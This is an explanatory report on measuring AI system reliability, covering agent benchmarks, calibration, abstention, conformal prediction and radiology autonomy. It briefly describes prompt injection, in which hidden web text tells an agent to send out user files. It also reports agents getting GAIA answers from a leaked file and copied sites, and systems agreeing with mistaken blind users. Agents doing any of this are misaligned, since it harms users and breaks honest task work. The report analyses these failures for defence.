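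The final study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released from early 2024 to mid-2026, one more than the preprint covered. Each model ran every task five times on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, an agent deals with airline customers through text and a database. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Neither benchmark mainly tests vision, so the results are weak evidence of how consistently a model reads a blurred label, although the same metrics would work for that.

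Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability, which averages the first three groups. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and almost not at all on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

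The size of the gap depends partly on the scale. The tracker's scores for its least and most accurate agents make this clear.

| | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |

An agent that fails five times in six still scores 0.69 for reliability, so the score has little room to rise. About four-fifths of the difference between the two agents comes from predictability. They barely differ in consistency, and they barely differ in robustness because almost every agent already scores near the maximum on it. On outcome consistency alone, the two agents score 0.80 and 0.85, and most of the weaker agent's 0.80 must come from repeatedly failing the same tasks. The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy is therefore less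 informative than the component scores, and a buyer should ask for those together with pass^k.

For a buyer, the most useful finding is that rewording the instructions reduced the most sensitive agent's accuracy by about a quarter, although agents handled broken tools well. Real users phrase the same request in many ways, and a test that uses one phrasing for each task doesn't measure this effect.

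Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to err would be reliable, but they argue that no current model is close, so differences like the one between the two office agents still matter. They also accept that consistency is sometimes unwelcome, for example in a brainstorming tool, and suggest leaving it out of the assessment in such cases.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, raised other objections. Equal weights suit no particular use, since a bank cares more about broken rules than about uneven running costs. The metrics may overlap, so the total could count the same quality twice. The confidence scores come from asking the agent how sure it is, and a model of uncertain reliability judges how severe any harm is. The researchers acknowledge that the weights and metrics are subjective choices and that the judge is a weakness, and they advise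 users to look at the individual metrics that matter to them. This advice answers the objection to equal weights but leaves the judge's accuracy unmeasured, so people still have to check its ratings.

Faults in a test can also make an agent look more consistent than it is. Before the final version, agents on GAIA could reach a file containing the answers, and many went straight to websites that host copies of the test. They also failed every spreadsheet task because a piece of software was missing. These faults hid variation between runs, since an agent would get the copied answers right every time and the spreadsheet tasks wrong every time. Princeton has since fixed both, but when a score barely varies between runs, it is worth checking a few logs to see how the agent got its answers.

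### Blur, noise and lost sensors

With multimodal systems, an evaluator can disturb one kind of input and leave the others alone. Deliberately blurring a clear photo isolates the effect of blur better than collecting blurred photos does, because the two versions differ only in the blur. But artificial blur may not look like the blur from a shaking hand, so the evaluator still needs real blurred photos to check the result.

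*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares nine ways of training a model to cope with settings it has not met before. The researchers trained 7,402 networks under standardised conditions. One of their datasets contains short video clips, with sound, of humans, animals and cartoon figures performing seven actions. They trained each model on two of these groups and tested it on the third. With clean video and audio, the best method averaged 71% accuracy.

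| Change to the input | Accuracy lost, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Wind noise in the audio | 0.8 to 4.2 for eight methods, none for the ninth |
| Video out of focus | 8.0 to 12.8 |
| No audio | 0.3 to 3.2 |
| No video | 36.5 to 43.9 |

Accuracy depended far more on video than on audio. SimMMDG, the second-best method on clean data, lost a third of a percentage point without audio but fell from 71% to 29% without video. Calling it a two-input system wrongly suggests that audio can back up video. In some tests, removing the audio raised accuracy. Adding a third input, a record of how things move between video frames, did not reliably help.

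Blur also changed the ranking. SimMMDG fell from second place to seventh, so despite its clean score, it would have been a poor choice for a camera that often loses focus. Dong and colleagues report that randomly withholding one input during training reduces the drop in performance when that input is later missing. A buyer who can't retrain the system can still test for this weakness by covering the camera or unplugging the microphone.

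The nine methods use fairly small models trained for the task. Large models trained on web data did much better on this dataset. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, reached 91% without any training on the clips. On another dataset, filmed by people working in kitchens, the best large model reached 40%, compared with 65% for the best of the nine methods. The blur and missing-input results come from tests of the nine methods, so a buyer of a large model needs to repeat those tests on it.

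An evaluator should choose disturbances from the operating domain and apply each at several strengths, because testing at only one strength can't show where performance collapses. An app that reads doses from photos might stay accurate until the letters are three pixels wide and then start outputting doses that aren't in the photo. The evaluator should record accuracy as well as whether the system detected the damage and requested a better input.

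### When the inputs contradict each other

A missing input is often easy to detect, because the signal stops. When two inputs work but disagree, each may look normal on its own, and the system has to decide which to rely on. Suppose a blind user photographs a box of 200 mg tablets and asks, "These are my 100 mg ones, aren't they?" An app that gives the question more weight than the picture will say yes. ChatGPT's live video feature showed a similar tendency to agree with blind users who were mistaken.

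Evaluators can easily make such cases by pairing a photo with a question that contains a false statement, or a video with the sound from another clip. For each case, they should record whether the system followed the correct input, followed the wrong one or pointed out the conflict. They should also reverse the pairs, so that the picture is sometimes wrong and the words are right, because a system that always follows the picture would otherwise pass.

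When a robotaxi's sensors disagree, the rule for settling the conflict determines which errors become rarer. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and each raise a false alarm on one clear stretch in 1,000, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either reports an obstacle, it misses one obstacle in a million but brakes unnecessarily on about two clear stretches in 1,000. If it brakes only when both report one, it misses about two obstacles in 1,000 but brakes unnecessarily on one clear stretch in a million. A developer who quotes the one-in-a-million figure should also give the rate of the other error.

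### Two sensors, one cause

That one-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/1,000, which is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one sensor's failure doesn't change the probability that the other has failed. Sensors on the same car are exposed to the same weather and share a power supply and software, so their failures are rarely independent.

Suppose heavy spray from lorries affects 1% of the cases, and in spray each sensor fails 5% of the time. In the other 99%, each fails about 0.05% of the time. Each sensor's overall failure rate is still 0.1%, or one in 1,000. Even if the sensors fail independently within the spray, the chance that both fail is

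0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.000025

or one in 40,000, which is 25 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. Nearly all the double failures happen in the spray, although 99% of the driving is in other conditions.

Sensors that share a part are more likely to fail together. If each of two sensors fails once in 1,000 cases, and one in ten of those failures comes from a power supply that serves both, then both fail together at least once in 10,000 cases. Adding a third sensor on the same supply hardly improves that figure. Giving the second sensor its own supply lowers it to about one in a million if nothing else links the two.

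Evaluators can find such a link with fewer than a million cases by counting how often the lidar failed when the camera did. In the spray example, 200,000 cases would contain about 200 camera failures. The expected number of cases in which both sensors fail would be about 0.2 if they were independent, but the spray raises it to five. It is better to test in spray deliberately and report that result separately, because a robotaxi on a wet motorway spends hours in it.

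Running the same model again provides limited redundancy because its failures are correlated. GPT-5 failed on about 42% of single runs in OSWorld. If its attempts had been independent, it would have failed ten times in a row on about one task in 5,000. It failed all ten on about 22% of tasks. Asking a second copy of a model to check the first has the same problem, since whatever misled one copy is likely to mislead the other. Correlated failures also occur across a fleet when thousands of copies meet the same condition on the same day.

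### Deliberate deception

The disturbances so far are accidental, but people can also deliberately place misleading material where a system will read it. A computer-use agent might open a web page containing an instruction, in pale text on a white background, to send the user's files elsewhere. A sticker with a false change of address on a parcel could mislead a delivery robot. Because the agent reads its user's instructions and the page's text with the same model, it may treat the stranger's words as orders. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. Rabanser and colleagues cite 2025 work on it by Nasr and others as a known way agents fail. They deliberately leave attacks out of their own metrics, so a high score on the Princeton robustness metrics is not evidence that an agent can resist attacks.

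A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs gives no upper limit on the failure rate under attack. The measured rate weights each input by how often it occurs, so an input that always causes a failure barely affects the rate if it is rare. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 ordinary web pages and obeys a stray instruction on one of them, for a measured failure rate of one in 100,000. An attacker who learns what was on that page can put the same text on a popular site, and every agent that visits may then fail. The model hasn't changed, but the input that causes the failure now occurs far more often. More testing on ordinary pages would make the measured rate more precise, but it wouldn't show how often the agent fails under attack.

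For the same reason, redundant sensors can't be relied on to protect against a deliberate attack. Two sensors that fail together once in 40,000 cases may fail together every time they encounter an object designed to fool both.

Pass@k is the useful measure for attacks, because an attacker needs only one success. If a trick works on 1% of tries and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An evaluator who reports a 1% success rate should therefore also report how many tries an attacker could make before being stopped, and what the testers knew about the system. Even then, the result depends on those testers' skill, and someone might find a better attack a week later.

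Since no test can put a dependable limit on how often attacks will succeed, the developer has to limit what a successful one can do. An agent that books trains doesn't need permission to read the user's email, and its bank card can have a £100 limit that the bank enforces, whatever the agent has read. The evaluator can test these limits by giving the agent a harmful order and checking that the bank or the mail server refuses the agent's request.

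## Check whether the system knows when to stop

A bank's spending limit restrains an agent from outside, but a system can also restrain itself by abstaining when an error seems too likely. Without a human fallback, abstention is the main technical substitute for the person who used to catch errors. The agent can stop at the bad invoices only if some signal distinguishes them from the good ones before anyone knows the right answer.

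The usual signal for when to stop is confidence, a score that estimates the probability that an answer is right. The system answers when the score is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 80% of answers with a confidence of 80% are right.

With well-calibrated confidence, the threshold follows from the costs. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, which weighs errors against refusals. The system should abstain when

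probability of error > cost of a refusal ÷ cost of an error

If a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as a refusal, a photo app that gives doses should abstain whenever its chance of error is above 1%. A refusal delays the user by a few minutes when a pharmacist is on call, but leaves the user without an answer when there is no pharmacist. If having no answer does ten times as much harm as the delay, the app should answer with up to a 10% chance of error. A developer who removes the pharmacist therefore has to reset the threshold, and may find that no threshold both serves users and meets the reliability bar.

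### Error rate and coverage

Suppose an app receives 10,000 requests and would get 8% of them, or 800, wrong if it answered them all. It abstains on the 2,000 with the lowest confidence, which contain 70% of the errors, or 560. The 8,000 answers it gives contain the other 240 errors, so the error rate falls from 8% to 3%. Researchers call the error rate on answered requests the "risk" and the share of requests answered, here 80%, the "coverage".

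The 2,000 refused requests also include 1,440 that the app would have got right. If a person handles all 2,000 and gets 2% of them wrong, users receive 10,000 answers with 280 errors, or 2.8%. When nobody is there to take over, a photo app's refusal leaves the user with a box they still can't identify. An agent might delay a payment until its owner returns, which could incur a late fee, and a robotaxi stops safely but strands its passenger.

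Users who are refused may also try again. If half of the 2,000 get an answer on a second attempt, and 10% of those answers are wrong because these were the hard cases, the total becomes 340 errors in 9,000 answers, or 3.8%. An evaluator should therefore follow each request to its final outcome instead of counting every attempt separately.

Moving the threshold trades coverage against risk, and a risk-coverage curve plots both for every threshold. For the same app, the curve might run through these points.

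| Coverage | Answers | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 800 | 8% |
| 80% | 8,000 | 240 | 3% |
| 60% | 6,000 | 90 | 1.5% |
| 40% | 4,000 | 40 | 1% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 16 | 0.8% |

If the app chose its refusals at random, the risk would stay at 8% however many it refused. With perfect confidence scores, it would refuse exactly the 800 errors and have no risk at 92% coverage. As this app refuses more, its risk falls quickly at first but then levels off, because some of its errors have very high confidence scores. If the limit is one error in 1,000, none of these thresholds meets it, and the app needs fewer confident errors rather than more refusals.

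A system with 2% risk at 50% coverage may be better or worse than one with 3% risk at 80% coverage, so a reliability claim has to give both risk and coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends adjusting one system's threshold until both systems have the same coverage before comparing their errors.

### Stated confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested this on two small models that handle images and text. For each of 100 food photographs, the models had to pick the correct name from four options, first with clean photos and then with 18 kinds and degrees of damage such as blur, glare and darkness. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. In the darkest photos,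 its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its stated confidence was still 87%. The other model mostly gave no usable number.

Ferdous also read the probabilities that the models assigned internally to the words of their answers. He compared the two signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Under strong glare, Qwen2-VL's stated confidence scored 0.69 and its internal probability 0.91. The gap was wider on clean photos, 0.49 against 0.92, but that comparison rests on only about one wrong answer. In the darkest photos the internal signal fell to 0.62, which a useless signal could score by chance. Ferdous advises checking a photo's brightness before it reaches the model, since neither signal reveals the problem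 afterwards.

Internal probabilities aren't a general solution either. In *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a larger model from the same family, answered 2,000 questions about everyday images with an average internal confidence of 99.9% and an accuracy of 55.6%. Every answer had a confidence of at least 90%, so a 90% threshold would have let every error through. These probabilities also aren't available for many commercial models.

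A system can score well on calibration even if its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. The most common score, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. An app that is right 92% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 92% has a calibration error of zero, but no confidence threshold can separate its 800 errors from its correct answers. A buyer should also ask for the risk-coverage curve.

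Training can improve the calibration score. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports cutting the calibration error of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098. But *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that the confidence stated by models trained this way still had little to do with the reasoning behind each answer. The link was weakest for the model's reading of the image, which a blind user can't check.

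A developer can instead train a second, smaller model to judge the answers. In *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026), the answering model returned the parts of the image it relied on, and the second model estimated whether those parts showed the right thing and supported the answer. For one VizWiz photo, OpenAI's o3 zoomed in on a can in the background instead of the one the user asked about, and the second model made the system abstain. The table gives the share of questions that o3 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro could answer within a fixed error limit, and their error rates when they answered every question.

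| Test | Error limit | o3, error rate on all | o3, coverage within limit | Gemini, error rate on all | Gemini, coverage within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* Bench (details in large photos) | 5% | 14.1% | 23.1% | 5.7% | 95.0% |
| HR-Bench-8k (very large photos) | 1% | 18.0% | 8.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| MME-RealWorld-Lite (diagrams, tables, aerial images) | 5% | 41.3% | 1.7% | 36.8% | 12.2% |
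| AdVQA (questions designed to fool models) | 10% | 27.6% | 8.2% | 18.6% | 33.3% |
| VizWiz (blind users' photos) | 20% | 53.1% | 11.7% | 56.4% | 8.1% |

Gemini's 95% on V* Bench is less impressive than it looks because the model was already close to the limit without abstaining. The VizWiz result matters most for open conditions. Even with one answer in five allowed to be wrong, the systems had to refuse about nine questions in ten. Some VizWiz questions can't be answered from the photo, so full coverage was never possible, and both models have successors. Even so, an app that refuses this many requests can't replace a sighted helper.

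These figures also overstate the method's performance, because the researchers chose each threshold using the right answers. In a stricter test, they set o3's threshold in advance using a different dataset and gave one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for a refusal. On VizWiz, o3 earned about 6 points per 100 questions, compared with about −59 if it had answered every question. Abstaining therefore prevented a lot of harm, but o3 still provided little help.

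*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested three leading vision-language models on 2,079 questions, many altered to be unanswerable. The models rarely abstained under ordinary instructions. They abstained more often when the image or text was missing, but when it was damaged or contradictory they tried to interpret it and answered, much as the app in the Cornell diary study did with unreadable text.

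### Agreement between answers

A developer who can't see inside a model can ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. A method called semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, so that "200 mg" and "two hundred milligrams" count as one, and then measures the spread:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, and an even split between two doses has an entropy of 0.69. The system abstains when the entropy is high.

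This works for some bad photos. In *VLM-UQBench* (2026), semantic entropy separated problem photos in VizWiz from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.89 for one model. But the methods did no better than chance for some of the reasons that make a question unanswerable. Sampling several answers is also expensive. Rodriguez and Rohrbach paid $9.83 per 100 questions for five answers each, compared with $1.85 for one. The five answers gave more coverage than their second model did on V* Bench, but gave none on VizWiz at the 20% limit.

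A model can make the same mistake every time, as GPT-5 did on the OSWorld tasks it failed in all ten runs. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites an experiment with text questions in which semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but scored 0.46 on errors the model repeated in all fifteen samples. In another experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. Disagreement among a model's answers can therefore justify abstaining, but a dangerous answer still needs a separate check when the answers agree.

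### Unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to examine the input rather than the answer. A detector compares each new input with the material the system was built and tested on, usually by turning both into lists of numbers and measuring the distance between them. If the distance is too large, the system abstains. The insect classifier needed a detector like this to abstain on leaves and trash.

When unfamiliar inputs are rare, such detectors can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of those but also rejects 5% of the familiar ones. It stops the system 585 times, and 495 of those stops are unnecessary. A person could quickly review each rejected input, but without a human fallback, every unnecessary stop turns away a user the system could have served.

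A model may also read an unfamiliar label correctly and misread a common one, so detecting unfamiliar inputs isn't the same as detecting errors. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 40,000 examples of objects that count as unfamiliar to current vision-language models. The models did notably worse on them, even though many belonged to common categories. A detector that only checks whether an object's category is familiar would miss an odd chair. Better accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection, either. Dong and colleagues found that some of their nine training methods raised accuracy but made the models worse at flagging their own errors or unfamiliar inputs.

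### Conformal prediction

These scores come with no guarantee, but conformal prediction adds one by testing them on cases with known answers. Suppose a developer has 99 labelled photos and calculates a misfit score for each, which measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label. The score could be, for example, 1 minus the probability the model gave that label. The 90th smallest of the 99 misfit scores becomes the cutoff. For a new photo, the system outputs every label whose misfit score is no higher than the cutoff, which may be one or several.

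If the new photo resembles the 99, in the sense that shuffling it in among them would make no statistical difference, its misfit score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The chance that it is among the lowest 90, and that the output therefore includes the correct label, is at least 90%. For n photos and an allowed miss rate of α, the cutoff is the k-th smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The guarantee holds for any model, however bad, though a bad model will need long lists of labels to achieve it. (Statisticians call the share of lists that include the right label "coverage" too. "Hit rate" avoids confusion with the share of requests answered.)

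Developers can turn this into an abstention rule by having the system answer only when its list contains a single label. But the guarantee covers all photos together, not the answered ones separately. Suppose 1,000 photos yield 400 single labels, of which 80 are wrong, and 600 longer lists, of which 20 omit the right label. The lists include the right label for 900 photos, which meets the 90% guarantee, but 20% of the system's answers are wrong.

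A variant of the method limits the error rate among the answers the system gives. It uses the lowest threshold at which a cautious upper estimate of that rate stays within the limit. *Look Again Before You Abstain* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied this variant to statements about which objects appear in a picture. Half of the statements were false. To keep the error rate below 5%, the model LLaVA-1.5 had to abstain on more than 80% of the statements.

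Xu and colleagues therefore let the system zoom in on parts of the picture before giving up. With errors limited to 10%, this raised the guaranteed coverage from 23% to 32%. But when they added zooming without recalculating the threshold, the error rate exceeded that limit in almost every trial. Zooming can only raise a statement's score, whether the statement is true or false, so more of both kinds pass the old threshold.

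Even a small technical change can void the guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) showed with eight language models that changing the temperature, or storing the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, alters the scores even when the questions stay the same. A developer who calibrates a model on a server and then compresses it to fit a phone has to calibrate it again.

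In open conditions, the inputs change too. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, calibrated three image-and-text models for a 90% hit rate on ordinary photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. On sketches of the same objects, the hit rate was about 86%. On a set of photographs chosen to be hard for image models, the three models' hit rates were 82%, 65% and 74%.

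The hit rate for some kinds of object was far below the average for sketches. It was under 70% for 10% to 12% of kinds, and zero for the worst. Nothing that Sharma and Dutta measured on the ordinary photographs predicted which kinds would fail. Raising the target to 99.9% lifted one model's worst hit rate only to 31%, and its lists then averaged 453 labels. Recalibrating with labelled sketches of every kind of object helped much more, but a developer can't collect labelled examples of conditions nobody has foreseen. The models are fairly small and the change from photos to sketches is abrupt, so the numbers won't apply to a medicine app, but the same danger exists there because the method gives no warning when its assumption fails.

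### X-ray reports and a narrower task

A developer can make abstention easier by narrowing the system's task. ChestLink, a program from Oxipit, reports on a chest X-ray only if it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. It leaves every other image to a radiologist.

In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) ran ChestLink on existing X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals, without using the results for care. Three specialists had judged 1,100 of the images abnormal. ChestLink held back 1,090 of these from automated reporting, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and missed one of the 617 critical cases. It correctly cleared 120 of the 429 normal images, so it could have spared radiologists from writing 7.8% of the reports.

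ChestLink would have issued 130 normal reports, and 10 of them (7.7%) would have been wrong by the specialists' standard. The 99.1% does not measure this error rate, which is high partly because 72% of these patients had abnormal images. If only 28% did, and the program performed the same on each kind of image, it would call about 20% of all images normal, and about 1.2% of those reports would be wrong. This supports the researchers' view that such programs suit outpatient clinics, where more people are healthy.

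The researchers call it meaningless to compare ChestLink's sensitivity with that of the radiologists' original reports, which caught 72.3% of the abnormal images. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, 190 of the radiologists' 299 misses were minor findings, which these hospitals don't routinely report. The radiologists also recognised 91.8% of the normal images, against ChestLink's 28%. A radiologist could match ChestLink's sensitivity by flagging nearly every image, but would be of little use.

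A later Danish study tested another commercial program at several thresholds on 1,961 patients. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* reports that the program could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of unremarkable images while catching at least 98% of the rest. It missed fewer critical findings than the radiologists' reports had, but its mistakes were on average more severe for the patient, so its threshold has to be stricter than one based only on the number of errors.

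Programs that write full reports attempt much more, and the quality of their work varies much more. *AI and Chest X-Rays*, published by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in February 2026, describes a comparison of four report-writing models by the Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong. Depending on the model, between 28% and 67% of the reports were acceptable, and between 5% and 55% contained hallucinations, such as a reference to an earlier scan that never took place. In an RSNA debate on whether AI should read chest X-rays alone, one speaker argued that reading these images no longer needs a medical degree, and the other argued that AI wasn't ready. In an informal poll, 68.4% of respondents sided with the second speaker.

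Hong concludes that autonomy requires zero hallucinations, a standard no radiologist meets. Her figures support her argument better than that standard does. A report contains many statements, and each one adds to the risk of an error, as each step does for an agent, whereas ChestLink produces only one statement and can withhold it.

Narrowing the task this way still relies on radiologists, who have to read the more than 90% of images that ChestLink doesn't clear. A clinic without a radiologist would get quick reports only for a few healthy patients. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that radiologists would also be left with the harder images and get less practice at recognising normal ones. Nobody would compare their reports with the program's, so the researchers suggest that radiologists read a random sample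 of the images it clears. Oxipit has European approval for autonomous use, but British rules still require a person to sign each report.

### Robots that plan their own stop

If a program gives no report on an X-ray, the X-ray is unchanged, but a drone that stops its mission is still in the air and needs somewhere to land. Carmakers and robot builders usually plan for such stops in advance, but a fixed instruction to land on the nearest roof doesn't work if that roof is on fire.

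*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a method that lets a robot choose its own safe stop. Large models are good at judging what is dangerous but too slow for an emergency, so FORTRESS runs them while the robot is operating normally. A vision-language model searches the robot's camera images for places that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs", and the robot stores their positions. Another model lists the kinds of danger to expect, such as heat or people nearby. The robot then uses a form of conformal prediction to set a threshold for each danger from descriptions of scenes known to be safe.

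When a separate monitor raises an alarm, the robot compares its surroundings with the listed dangers and plans a path to a stored location that avoids them. On a drone, finding landing places took 5.8 seconds, and listing dangers took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. The safety check took about a hundredth of a second, and planning the path took about 1.3 seconds. At ten metres a second, the drone covers 13 metres while it plans the path, and it would cover another 58 metres if it had to find a landing place first.

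The safety check in FORTRESS makes mistakes. In a room under construction, a walking robot called ANYmal had to distinguish, for example, a ladder from a ladder with a person on it. The best version of FORTRESS recognised 82% of unsafe scenes and accepted 98% of safe ones. Two other versions, which differed only in the model that turned descriptions into numbers, recognised 59% and 51% of unsafe scenes. A slower reasoning model, o4-mini, recognised every unsafe scene but rejected 30% of the safe ones. The vision-language model also sometimes proposed landing places near people or cars.

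FORTRESS depends on the monitor as well. If the monitor misses the danger, the robot never uses the plan. The method also assumes that the robot still works, so it doesn't cover one that has already collided with something or caught fire. In the drone tests, the drone got its position from motion-capture sensors, which a drone over a city wouldn't have.

### When stopping is dangerous

Whether stopping is safe depends on the alternatives. A robotaxi that stops in a motorway lane may be in more danger than one that drives slowly to the next exit using its remaining sensors. The robotaxis that stood at intersections during the San Francisco blackout put people elsewhere at risk by blocking fire engines. A household robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil hasn't reached a safe state. For a blind pedestrian who relies on an app to cross a road, silence halfway across can be worse than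 an uncertain instruction.

False alarms add to the danger. Suppose a car's monitor prevents one crash in every million miles but raises 2,000 alarms over the same distance. Each alarm stops the car, and one stop in 1,000 leads to a crash because the car behind doesn't brake in time. The monitor then causes two crashes for each one it prevents. A more sensitive monitor could make the car less safe, even though it would catch more real faults.

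A system can often avoid stopping at a harmful point by deciding earlier whether to proceed. A robot can check its confidence before it lifts the pan, and a travel agent can make the new booking before cancelling the old one. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) studies models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It tracks how well confidence matches success over the course of a task and identifies natural points to intervene. If part of a task is dangerous to interrupt, the system should need more confidence to start that part than to continue it.

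Evaluators can test this by forcing the system to stop at random moments in a simulator, on a closed track or, for computer-use agents, on a copy of the real accounts. For each stop, they should record the state the system ends in, how long it can stay there, and what harm follows if nobody comes. They should also force stops at the worst moments they can think of, such as on a level crossing or between two payments, because random stops will rarely happen at those moments.

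## Calculate how much evidence the bar demands

Blurring photos and forcing stops can reveal how a system fails. To show that it fails less often than the reliability bar allows, an evaluator has to count failures over enough trials, and a stricter bar requires more of them. A system with no failures in 300 trials may be excellent, but a system that fails once in every 150 trials on average would also get that result about one time in seven.

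### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that a clean trial leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

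p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A system with a higher rate would complete n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report operations without complications, and advises using it when there are more than 30 patients.

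A bar of one failure in 10,000 therefore requires 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.74, and the test needs about 47,000 trials. If two occur, it becomes 6.30, and the test needs 63,000.

The evaluator has to fix the number of allowed failures in advance. Suppose a developer plans 30,000 trials and adds another 17,000 only if one fails. A system exactly at the bar then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%, and each further extension raises it again.

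Good systems can also fail the test. One that fails half as often as the bar allows has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. For an 80% chance of passing, it needs a test of about 194,000 trials that allows up to 12 failures. Developers who want a short test need a system far better than the bar. One that fails a tenth as often as the bar allows passes the 30,000-trial test 74% of the time, and the 47,000-trial version, which allows one failure, 92% of the time.

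### How many miles a car would need

The best-known use of this calculation is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND. It used the 2013 rates for American drivers as benchmarks.

| Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a failure to show the car is no worse | Miles to show the car is better, if it is 20% better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 deaths | 275 million | 11 billion |
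| 77 reported injuries | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| 190 reported crashes | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles comes from the rule of three, which here means dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The mileage in the last column allows for failures and is enough for a car that is 20% better than human drivers to have an 80% chance of proving it. It is so large because a 20% difference is hard to detect when events are rare. A car that killed 80% fewer people would have an 87% chance of proving itself better than human drivers in about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed.

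RAND's hypothetical test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A fleet of 3,000, the size of Waymo's in February 2026, would take five months at the same pace. But a company with 3,000 cars on the road is already carrying passengers, so this evidence comes too late to inform the decision to release the car.

Kalra and Paddock also treated the human rate as fixed and known, which makes their figures optimistic. The American death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles, and many injuries and minor crashes go unreported.

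### What breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent and that neither the system nor the mix of conditions changes. Trials in open conditions rarely meet any of these assumptions.

**Trials from the same person or place resemble each other.** Suppose a photo app misreads one label in 100 for one user in 100, perhaps because of an unusual kind of packaging, and never errs for anyone else. Its overall failure rate is one in 10,000. If 200 users each take 150 readings in a trial, the chance of no failures is 21%, compared with 5% if all 30,000 readings were independent. The chance is higher because the trial may include only one affected user or none.

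The design effect, used above to widen the margin in the Cornell diary study, gives a rough correction. With 150 readings per user and a within-user correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.05, or 8.45. The 30,000 readings are then worth about 3,550 independent ones, and a trial with no failures supports a claim of one failure in about 1,200 readings instead of one in 10,000.

At that correlation, one user's readings are worth at most 1/0.05, or 20, independent readings, however many he makes, so 200 users are worth at most 4,000. If each user made ten readings, the evaluator would need 4,350 users and 43,500 readings. The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from a trial without failures, so he must use an earlier trial or milder errors that occur more often. For a robotaxi, the clusters are streets, days and storms, so a million miles on the same few roads provides much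 less information than a million miles spread across a city.

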